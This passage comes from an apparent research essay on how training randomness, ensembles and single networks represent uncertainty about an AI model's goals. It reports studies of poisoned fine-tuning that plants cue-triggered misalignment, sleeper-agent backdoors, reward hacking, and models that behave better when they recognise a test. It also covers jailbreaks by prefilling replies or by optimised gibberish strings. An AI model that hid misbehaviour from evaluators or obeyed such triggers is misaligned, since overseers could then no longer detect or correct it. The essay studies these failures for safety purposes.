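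Other studies also find that the seed changes the size of an effect more than its direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs with different seeds all made each model more harmful than its base version. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) searched for alternatives by varying the learning schedule, but did not find strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The study could also predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning.

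That result supports the view that fine-tuning is a form of conditioning, since the outcome seems to depend largely on what the pretrained model already contains. Yang and Park likewise found that the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. When they fine-tuned seven networks with 14 seeds each, only the networks of middling quality varied much from seed to seed.

The remaining variation then lies mostly between pretrained models. An ensemble of fine-tunings of one base model would cover little of it, and separate pretraining runs would cover more but at far greater cost. Developers who compare only fine-tuned copies of one model might conclude that an ensemble adds nothing, even though theirs has hardly sampled the alternatives.

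### Agreement between larger networks

Differences between pretrained models may shrink as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the average KL divergence between the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The models became similar early in training and then diverged, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. If this trend continues, very large models might make nearly the same predictions on ordinary text whatever their seed.

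However, the models converged sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words, which probably carry more information about a persona. An average over ordinary text also provides little evidence about the rare contexts in which two goals lead to different actions.

Kirsch offers a possible explanation for growing agreement, and it gives the replacement claim its most direct support. Suppose we divide many networks into several ensembles of equal size. The total disagreement then has two parts:

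disagreement among all networks = disagreement between ensembles + disagreement within ensembles

As each ensemble grows, its average approaches the average over all possible networks, so the disagreement between ensembles shrinks to zero and only the disagreement within them remains. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network works somewhat like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. If so, wide networks would agree with each other as large ensembles do, and any one of them could replace the rest.

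If an internal mixture replaces an ensemble, the disagreement between networks that people use as a warning of unfamiliar inputs would shrink. Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested on pictures of house numbers. As the classifiers were combined into larger groups, disagreement between the groups collapsed and became a slightly worse way to detect the unfamiliar pictures. In an experiment with handwritten digits, disagreement also fell as single networks became wider, but detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly.

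Wide networks may agree for a different reason. Kirsch cites a theory in which infinitely wide networks, under suitable conditions, all converge to the same function regardless of their starting weights. That function need not preserve any of the alternatives. In terms of the earlier table, two networks that both give 0.5 agree as much as two that both give 0.1, but only the first pair keeps both goals open. Kirsch recovered some hidden disagreement by splitting trained image networks into smaller ones, which supports the idea that a network can contain an ensemble. Nobody has shown the same for a language model's goals.

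### Exact Bayesian averaging and the prior

An online exchange about Bayesian approaches to AI safety raised the question of what exact averaging would add to an ensemble. One participant, Skalse, is a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a family of methods meant to ensure that AI systems reliably avoid harmful behaviour. Skalse argued that Bayesian methods might make misgeneralization less likely, or at least easier to detect, because traditional machine learning keeps only one hypothesis at a time.

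The other participant asked whether neural networks are already implicit ensembles of a vast number of models. Skalse thought that they probably are, to some extent, but that they often give far too much weight to one pattern and too little to others that fit the data equally well. As examples, Skalse mentioned the agent that runs right instead of seeking coins and a network that was supposed to distinguish types of tank but learned to distinguish night from day. On this view, a network can contain a mixture with the wrong probabilities, which the third premise rules out.

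The sceptic then argued that a Bayesian learner with the same prior as ordinary neural networks should produce an average similar to an ensemble's, because its posterior will include many networks that have learned the same misleading pattern. If the learner has a better prior, developers could perhaps build that prior into ordinary training instead. Skalse accepted that with a neural-network prior, the Bayesian learner and a large ensemble would behave very similarly in the limit. But he suggested that an explicit Bayesian method might still approximate the average with less computation, make theoretical guarantees easier to prove, handle very improbable events better, or have a prior that people can inspect and change. He described these advantages as speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse.

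The phrase "in the limit" matters because real ensembles are small. If 5% of the posterior belongs to networks with a different goal, a random sample of ten networks has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of them. With 60 networks, that chance falls to about 5%. Skalse's impression was that an ensemble of five does not help very much with unfamiliar inputs. The benefits are clearer on familiar data. Jordahn and colleagues trained each of their networks 30 times and found that performance improved significantly as ensembles grew to 20 members, on every dataset and with every method they tried. Most of their networks were image classifiers, and none was a large pretrained language model.

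The sceptic also asked how a system that had to satisfy a million hypotheses could act. Skalse replied that hypotheses can differ in detail and agree on what matters. Each possible floor plan of an unknown building may have a probability below one in a million, yet nearly all of them include a door. An internal mixture can use the same kind of agreement, provided that it includes the hypotheses under which a proposed action would be unacceptable.

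Averaging more networks cannot correct a prior that strongly favours the wrong goal. The sceptic gave the example of schemers, models that behave well in training to pursue other goals later. Skalse saw no good reason to expect a Bayesian posterior over agents to give much weight to models that do not scheme. Skalse had proposed Bayesian methods for predicting the world, not for choosing an agent.

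An internal mixture's prior comes partly from human text, so it differs somewhat from the prior of an ensemble trained only on rewards. If training on that text gives the intended goal substantial probability and post-training preserves it, a single language model could retain a goal that every member of such an ensemble had lost. But the model could instead give too much probability to a goal that is common in fiction, and an ensemble of models trained on the same text would probably share that error.

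## Whether one network can reveal its own uncertainty

When the members of an ensemble give different answers, comparing them shows that the training data left the matter open. The hypotheses in an internal mixture may disagree just as much, but the network combines them into one set of probabilities before producing any output, so their disagreement can serve as a warning only if someone can recover it.

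### Random outcomes and unknown facts

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a randomly chosen person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, people may be evenly divided, and more data would not change the prediction. Or everyone may choose the same label but the network has not learned which, and more data would move the prediction towards that label.

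A joint prediction, which covers two people's labels at once, separates the two cases:

| | Both rabbit | Both duck | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are evenly divided | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Everyone agrees, but the label is unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both rows give a probability of 0.5 that one person's label is "rabbit". But if people are divided, two people's labels agree half the time, and the network learns nothing about one from seeing the other. The first label determines the second if everyone agrees.

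Running an ordinary network twice does not reveal the difference, because the two runs draw independently from the same probabilities and so agree half the time in both cases. To reveal it, the second prediction has to take the first answer into account, and both answers have to depend on the same hidden fact. For example, if a language model is equally likely to portray an honest adviser or a flatterer, two answers within one conversation come from the same character, while answers from two separate conversations may come from different ones.

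A simple test of a language model's uncertainty is to put one possible answer in the prompt and ask the question again. The probability the model gives that answer should rise if the model lacked the relevant fact, but should hardly change if it had many acceptable answers to choose from. However, text often repeats itself, so an ordinary model may also repeat an answer just because it is in the prompt, and the test cannot easily separate this copying from uncertainty.

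Osband and colleagues prove that a network can have a small loss on single predictions and still lead to choices no better than random guesses, whereas a small enough loss on joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal choices.

### Networks with a random input

An epistemic neural network, as Osband and colleagues define it, takes a random input z as well as the ordinary input x. Its joint prediction is

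p(y₁,y₂|x₁,x₂) = ∫ p(y₁|x₁,z) p(y₂|x₂,z) p(z) dz

Both predictions use the same z. For the drawing with an unknown label, the network could answer "rabbit" when z is positive and "duck" when z is negative, so the two answers would always agree. An ensemble is a special case in which z selects one member.

Their own design, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one that is already trained. It takes z and some of the large network's activations as input, and adds its output to the large network's. One part of the epinet has fixed random weights, which make its output vary with z from the start. Training adjusts the other part until the combined output fits the data for every likely z. The predictions should then stop varying with z where the data determine the answer, but still vary somewhat elsewhere.

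Osband and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding an epinet to a network hardly changed the accuracy of its single predictions. But its joint predictions were much better than those of an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, even though the network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) extends the comparison to data that differs from the training data, and also reports that epinets gave much better joint predictions than ordinary networks and ensembles.

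### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use a more direct method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a network to predict both, showing it the first answer before it predicts the second. The title refers to an exam, where a student who already knows the answer gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's answers.

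Let p(y) be the probability the network first gives to an answer y, and p(y|y) the probability it gives to y after seeing that someone else answered y. The measure of missing knowledge is

V(y) = p(y) [p(y|y) − p(y)]

If people are evenly divided about the drawing, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If they all agree on a label the network has not learned, V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. This equals the network's squared error, because the true probability is 0 or 1 and its estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.5 either way.

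Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the average squared error in p(y) if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs it gives a 30% probability occur 30% of the time. This also yields confidence intervals. If V is 0.0005, for example, the true probability lies within 0.1 of the network's estimate in at least 95% of such cases. The proof makes no assumption about how the answers arise, but the guarantee holds only on average over questions, not for each one.

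They tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled, so the true proportions were known fairly well. In a harder version, they added more classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares the squared error that each method estimated for itself with its actual squared error:

| Method | Estimated, original task | Actual, original task | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
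|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network with a Gaussian-process output | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder task, but its members disagreed no more than before. They had probably all failed to tell the same pictures apart and produced similar wrong probabilities. A single network trained on pairs can therefore detect some errors that an ensemble misses. The epinet also underestimated its error on both tasks, despite its strong results on ImageNet.

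In another experiment, a small transformer learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Johnson and colleagues used the ratio p(y)/p(y|y), which should be 1 when the network knows the correct probability and lower when it does not. For the 2,506th digit, which the network had not learned, the statement that the digit is six scored 0.25. Filtering out statements with a poor score left fewer false statements than other common filters did.

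In a third experiment, experts crossed a frozen lake and always knew which part of the ice was unsafe, but the network's input showed the unsafe part only half the time. When that part was hidden, an ordinary imitator would cross at random, which is the self-delusion problem from Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog. In the same situation, the network trained on pairs rejected the crossings and kept to paths around the lake.

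The method requires two independent answers to the same question. Most text does not contain such pairs, but Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting them for fine-tuning. The method also depends on calibration, which can fail on unfamiliar text. In the π experiment, the ratio should not have exceeded 1, but it occasionally reached 10,000 or more. This tended to happen when the first answer was malformed and unlike anything in training.

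### Letting a model simulate more data

Ye and Namkoong's *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* uses long continuations of the observed data instead of pairs. If the average of the generated data varies widely between continuations, the model is uncertain about the hidden variable.

Suppose a model follows Laplace's rule and has seen one head in two flips. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next flip. If it generates many continuations, each thousands of flips long, the proportion of heads varies between continuations with a standard deviation of 0.22. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the model still gives heads a probability of 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.016.

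Ye and Namkoong propose applying this to a psychiatric questionnaire, where a model would simulate a patient's answers to questions not yet asked. The same approach could test a model's uncertainty about an adviser's honesty. If the adviser is honest throughout half of the continuations and flatters throughout the rest, the model is unsure which kind of adviser it is portraying. It is portraying an inconsistent adviser if honest and flattering replies alternate within every continuation.

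An ordinary transformer violates exchangeability because it uses each item's position. In Ye and Namkoong's tests, changing which items the attention layers could use brought the networks much closer to the exact posterior, with 41 times fewer parameters. Ye and Namkoong describe their contribution as conceptual, and their examples are deliberately simple.

A narrow spread also does not prove the model is right. If the true source matches none of the model's hypotheses, a long context makes the model settle on the closest one. The spread then shrinks towards zero while the error remains.

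Research on prompting language models has since taken up the distinction between random and unknown outcomes, and in 2025 Jayasekera and colleagues proposed a method for separating the two. Tests of the models give reason for caution, however. Falck and colleagues found more violations of the martingale property in longer continuations, and in *BayesBench* (2026) larger models often moved towards certainty too soon. If such a model also overreacts to its own simulated data, its continuations will become extreme and exaggerate its uncertainty.

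### Alternatives that other networks hold

All of these methods can recover disagreement between the hypotheses within one network. They reveal much less about the other networks that fit the same data, which belong to the outer level of the two-level formula for uncertainty.

Suppose the training data fit both an honest adviser and a flattering one, but the trained network assigns the honest adviser a probability of only 0.01. Two answers from its simulated adviser will nearly always agree, and almost every long continuation will show a flatterer. The same would happen if the data had ruled out honesty, so we cannot tell from the network's joint prediction that another training run might have kept the odds even.

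Training on pairs of replies doesn't solve this. If honest advisers and flatterers gave the same reply to every question in the training data, two sample replies would not reveal that the two groups differ on other questions. The pair predictor could be perfectly calibrated on the training questions and still have a single goal on a new question.

An epinet comes closest to an exception, since its random input is meant to represent different functions that fit the data. But which functions it represents depends on the fixed random part its designers chose and on which activations it reads. In CoinRun, for example, an epinet that reads only activations with no information about the coin cannot represent a policy that seeks the coin.

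### An imitator that asks for help

Another approach keeps the alternatives as separate, explicit hypotheses. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns from a demonstrator, such as a human expert, and can hand any decision over to the demonstrator. The imitator stores a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.

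At each step, the imitator ranks the models by posterior probability. A model stays in the leading set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives it:

probability of taking action a = min over leading models of π(a)

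probability of asking = 1 − Σ min π(a)

When the leading models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left. With two leading models and two possible actions, one serving goal G1 and the other G2, the results are as follows:

| G1 action, first model | G1 action, second model | Imitator takes G1 action | Imitator takes G2 action | Imitator asks |
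|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Averaging the models would give the G1 action a probability of 0.5 in each of the first three rows. But the imitator queries the demonstrator when the models disagree, and not when they agree that the demonstrator chooses at random. It also doesn't query the demonstrator in the last row, which is safe only if one of those models is right.

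The rule also protects against a model that predicts well for a long time and then recommends something harmful. The imitator cannot take an action that any leading model rules out. So as long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading models, a bad model can only trigger a request for help, and cannot make the imitator do something the demonstrator would never do.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model has prior probability w, the chance that it ever leaves the leading set is at most α/w. They also prove that requests for help become rare over time, because the expected sum of their cubed probabilities is finite. Finally, they prove that an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the true model stays in the leading set and the world responds to an action in the same way whoever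 takes it.

In their toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the demonstrator, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of those steps.

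The guarantees are much weaker than this performance. If all the models start equally probable, the chance of losing the true one is at most about 5 in a billion. But the bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 in any case. So the theorem shows that requests eventually become rare, but not that this happens within a useful time.

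Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The true demonstrator has to be among the models, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Designers also have to choose α without knowing the true model's prior probability. Too large an α may exclude the true model, while too small an α will make the imitator ask for help too often.

Another objection is that the method does not carry over to neural networks. Ordinary training produces one network, with no list of rivals and no theorem that limits its errors. Training from several random starts could supply rivals, but they may all make the same mistake, as the agents in CoinRun did. However, any learning method that works well must approximate Bayesian inference to some extent, so it might be possible to prove a useful bound on errors for a modified form of training.

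One suggestion is to train a single network to ask for help, using a huge variety of artificial environments. Training would reward good predictions, penalise bad ones and do neither when the network asked. If the real world resembled a random draw from those environments, a network that almost never made a serious mistake during training would probably not make one in use.

But the real world differs from any practice environment. A network that reads current text can learn the date and much else, so it could behave well during practice and differently afterwards. The guarantee therefore again depends on the truth being among the possibilities the designers provided for, which is the first weakness that Cohen and colleagues name.

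### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal would use explicit hypotheses at a much larger scale. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a Bayesian posterior over theories, where a theory is more probable if it fits the data better or can be stated more briefly. If two theories fit equally well, each extra bit needed to state one halves its probability relative to the other. This preference for short theories could favour the wrong goal. If "go right" took ten fewer bits to state than "get the coin", it would remain 1,024 times as probable after any number of CoinRun levels that fit both.

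A posterior would still give the longer theory some probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows that if the true theory is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability does not end up below δ times its prior. This holds because one divided by this posterior never increases on average as data arrive. With a prior of 1% and δ = 0.05, the long-run lower bound is 0.05%. A cautious system could therefore consider every theory above such a bound and reject an action if any of them predicts serious harm.

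No computer could store all these theories, so the plan is to train a network, the Predictor, to approximate the posterior. It resembles the prior-data fitted networks that output a Bayesian prediction in one pass, but it predicts whether statements are true. In the current version, set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the Predictor takes a statement and a context and estimates the statement's probability, either directly or by averaging over possible explanations proposed by a second component, the Explainer.

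The Predictor is supposed to estimate the probability that a statement is true, whoever might make it, whereas an ordinary language model's answer depends on which persona the context suggests. The Predictor's training data attach a context to each statement, which matters because we can be certain that somebody wrote a sentence and still doubt that it is true.

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favours a version of the Predictor because of what its predictions cause once people use them. The paper gives separate semi-formal arguments that the predictions will be accurate and that the outputs will be safe. Both arguments depend on how closely the Predictor approximates the posterior.

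Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built and intended as a guardrail for other AI systems.

Because the Predictor is a single network, its probabilities do not necessarily show where another Predictor trained on the same data would disagree. Consequence-invariant training removes one source of error on new questions, but limited data and an imperfect search for weights can still cause errors.

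The main advantage over an ordinary ensemble would be the inclusion of theories too improbable for a small ensemble to contain. Critics object that a system that refused to act whenever any such theory predicted harm might never act, because the theory that "anything that people don't understand is harmful" would probably always have some probability. Supporters reply that developers could at least choose the threshold for refusal and change it with the stakes, although they can also do this with an ordinary classifier's output.

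Finding out what a theory implies about harm is a harder problem. The proposal allows for uncertainty about which outcomes count as harmful, so a cautious system could reject a plan that is harmful by any plausible definition. But those definitions have to be connected to what the theories predict. If a theory is an unreadable piece of a network, people may be unable to tell whether it predicts that a plan is safe or only that the plan will look safe to them. More accurate probabilities for such theories would not solve this problem.

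## Whether uncertainty about goals moves to deployment

The second claim starts from the reasonable observation that if the context determines which persona answers and which goal that persona pursues, asking which goal training gave the model seems pointless. The open question would be which contexts the model will be used in.

Averaged over everything a deployed model does, the probability that it pursues a goal g is

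p(g) = Σ p(c) p(g|c,w)

Here c is a context, p(c) is the share of the model's use with that context, and w is the weights. p(g|c,w) is also unknown, although the claim treats p(c) as the only unknown. It depends on the selection rule, which training fixes along with the weights, and nobody can yet read that rule off the weights. A context also grows during a conversation, so it matters whether the persona selected at the start lasts. That depends partly on training and partly on what the user and the model write.

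Suppose two training runs produce models that both pursue the intended goal in ordinary conversation. When a request mentions ships, one model still pursues that goal, while the other pursues a different goal in a tenth of its replies. A developer who knew every future request still could not tell which model training had produced, so only the uncertainty about the mix of contexts moves entirely to deployment.

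### Fish recipes and insecure code

Fine-tuning can produce a model like the second one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) generated 3,000 fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. Apart from the poison, the two sets differed only in whether the dish was a fish dish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes were poisoned.

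For the test, they took the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used to detect emergent misalignment and wrote a sea-related version of each. The models gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions, whatever the mixture. The sea-related versions did produce some, as three of the pairs show for GPT-4o trained with 20% poisoned recipes:

| Generic question | Misaligned answers | Sea-related version | Misaligned answers |
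|---|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | The same, for a seafood dinner | 1.4% |
| Boredom on a road trip | 0% | Boredom on a fishing trip | 8.7% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe, so the model had learned harmful behaviour beyond poisoning fish. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears only when the context contains certain cues.

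The result makes sense if training examples are evidence about the assistant's character. An assistant whose character changes with the subject could have written all the examples, whereas a wholly helpful one would not have written the fish recipes and a wholly malicious one would not have written the others.

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original study of emergent misalignment with helpful replies to ordinary chat requests, so the harmful examples looked nothing like the harmless ones. They then asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt instructing the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format for text inside a program. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the code-like format. Without the format, its rate stayed below 0.4%, even with 90% insecure code.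 For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 31.2% and 2.1%.

Diluting the bad data removed nearly all the misalignment visible without the cue, but reduced misalignment much less when the cue was present. In the code-like format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time when 90% of the data was insecure code, only slightly more often than when 20% was. Mixtures with 5% insecure code still produced some misaligned answers in this format.

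These figures also partly support the second claim. If a model gives misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in code-like contexts and 0.4% of the time elsewhere, its overall rate is 0.6% when code-like contexts make up 1% of its use and 11% when they make up half. Real rates would be lower, because the eight questions are unusually good at bringing out misalignment, but the same weights could be almost harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

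### Repairs that leave the cue in place

Developers who discover misalignment usually train the model further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on models fine-tuned only on insecure code, using up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat replies. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. In the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for the plain questions. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in that format.

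*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found a larger effect in a more realistic setting. It studied models that had learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and had become broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in many steps.

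This is the CoinRun problem again, because chat-like examples fit an assistant that is harmless everywhere just as well as one that is harmless only in chat. Training therefore leaves the selection rule open for the same reason that it can leave a single goal open. Even if the goal depends on the context, it is still uncertain what training produced.

Inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts so that they request the bad behaviour, had a similar weakness. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the questions came inside a request for class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though the request stated that the answer contained no deliberate errors. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. The GPT-4.1 result is hard to explain if training examples act only as evidence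 of character. Code written for teaching is no sign of malice, so on that view the request for class materials should not have brought out a malicious persona.

Two features of realistic training reduced the problem, namely using answers the model had written itself and using answers written with reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. When they repeated that prompt in the test, 21.6% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned, and 3.1% after training on answers together with the reasoning behind them. When the researchers removed the reasoning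 text, the rate was still only 6.3%, so the improvement was not simply due to the reasoning excusing the false answers.

These experiments all used small amounts of supervised fine-tuning rather than full reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues call this a toy setting and stress that the repairs often lower the rate of misaligned answers even when the cue is present. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% in their reinforcement learning runs, but they tested the models without the inoculation prompt in the context.

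### Cues that training never contained

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which Betley and colleagues published in December 2025, suggests that even a developer who knew the training data could not list every dangerous cue. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. It had inferred both the cue and the behaviour from what it had learned about the films before this training.

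The same paper introduced a dataset with 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 harmless examples. Each question paired with a biographical answer asked for an unusual answer format. A model trained on this dataset took on the Hitler persona when a question asked for that format and otherwise behaved normally.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these data ten times, adding a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They then asked the model its name in the unusual format. In nine of the ten runs, this inoculation suppressed the persona when the test had no system prompt. But when they restored the inoculation prompt, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. The persona also appeared when the system prompt told the model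 to be funny when roleplaying, and when it told the model never to adopt an unexpected character.

The effect of the last of these instructions is hard to explain if the model treats the prompt as evidence about who is speaking. A system prompt that forbids unexpected characters should then make them less probable, whereas a learned response to the words "unexpected characters" would occur despite the "never". The selection rule here looks more like a reaction to surface features than an inference about the speaker, so reasoning about what a prompt implies will not always predict its effect.

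The runs also gave different results, although they used the same base model, training data and test context and differed only in random seed. When instructed to be funny, some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. Even knowing every deployment context would therefore not have been enough to predict which persona would answer.

The spread depended on the inoculation prompt. With another prompt, which asked for the answer a well-known twentieth-century person would give, the persona returned only for system prompts very close to the original. The effect on the eight general questions was also weaker. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the inoculation prompt.

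Accidental cues could easily enter commercial training. Different teams and suppliers contribute post-training data, often in different formats. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Murray and colleagues showing that models learn unintended links between format and content from such data. Once a model has learned a conditional behaviour, further training may not remove it. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained "sleeper agents" that misbehaved only when a chosen trigger was present, and in some cases the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

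### When the selection rule serves a goal

The selection rule links cues to personas. On the router view, these links can together amount to a goal that no persona has, such as keeping users engaged. The persona then changes with the context, but this goal stays the same because it comes from what post-training rewarded.

Marks and colleagues expect three limits on such a goal. The mechanism that chooses personas would be simple compared with the personas themselves, so it might stop working in situations far from its training, and its goal would probably be easy to guess from what developers had rewarded. The system could also never pursue the goal openly, because it would always speak as some persona.

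The goal would still be hard to find by examining one persona at a time. In the earlier example, the system hides what it knows about the 2024 Olympics by switching from Alice to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A follow-up question about a 2022 election might expose the switch, because Bob should not know the result, whereas Alice would know it even if she were lying about the Olympics. But the system could switch back to Alice as soon as the subject changed, and the two answers would then look just like Alice's lie. To detect a goal in the selection rule, researchers would need to look for what the choices of persona have in common across many contexts.

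A model that tries to satisfy its grader poses a similar problem for the second claim, because the context changes the model's behaviour but not its aim.

### Whether the selected persona lasts

A model that starts a conversation in the right persona can still leave it later. The studies of drift found that long or emotional exchanges can move a model away from the Assistant, and some short inputs do so at once. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Nasr and colleagues in which an AI assistant, told to repeat one word many times, eventually produced text resembling its pretraining data. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it wrote a long continuation of a computer program. No helpful person would respond in either way, so the network had most likely stopped simulating the Assistant and gone back to continuing documents.

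The words already in a reply strongly influence what follows. People often obtain harmful help by writing the start of the model's answer themselves, such as a cheerful agreement to assist. This works because a refusal would then contradict what the Assistant appears to have just said. Zou and colleagues used automatic optimisation to find near-gibberish strings that make a model begin its reply this way by itself. Users who search for such inputs also change the mix of contexts the model receives, since a string that would never occur by chance can become common once someone publishes it.

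How well a persona resists such an opening depends on training as well as on the user. Wen and colleagues' two checkpoints had the same post-training but differed widely in how well they resisted it.

### What a clean result covers

If part of the uncertainty is about the selection rule, developers can reduce it by testing before deployment. If a model answers eight questions 100 times each and none of the 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate of misaligned answers to those questions is probably below about 0.4%. A higher rate would have produced at least one misaligned answer with a probability of at least 95%.

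That bound applies only to contexts like the ones tested. If a cue occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 800 conversations has less than a 1% chance of including it, but ten million conversations in deployment would include it about 100 times. Testers can do much better if they know what to look for. Dubiński and colleagues knew to write questions about the sea, but they think someone who had not seen the harmful training data would be unlikely to guess the right cues, and they doubt that searching every possible cue is practical. They suggest testing as widely as possible and using tools that look for unintended behaviour arising from the structure of post-training data.

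A model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Some models behaved safely in chat but unsafely in agentic tasks, and a developer who had run only the chat-like tests would have wrongly concluded that safety training had solved the problem.

### Tests as a context of their own

More testing helps only if the model treats a test like ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability and a capacity for deception could appear harmless in evaluations and behave differently after deployment. The same result follows without any intent to mislead if the selection rule links tests to a careful persona.

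Models represent the difference between tests and real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a network's activations) on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts in real use, and they classified existing safety tests as tests. Chinese models seldom showed awareness of being tested at that time, but by June 2026 they were close to American ones, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

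A network can represent a difference without acting on it, so the important evidence comes from interventions. Marks and colleagues describe a study in which Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when someone told it that it was being evaluated or when it could infer this, so evaluation had become a cue, much as fish had for the recipe models.

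Other researchers manipulated models' awareness of being tested. In experiments described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning made covert behaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from an Anthropic safety report, in which suppressing a model's internal representation of being in a test moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention the test less often. Suppressing a representation may have other side effects, but both results suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test.

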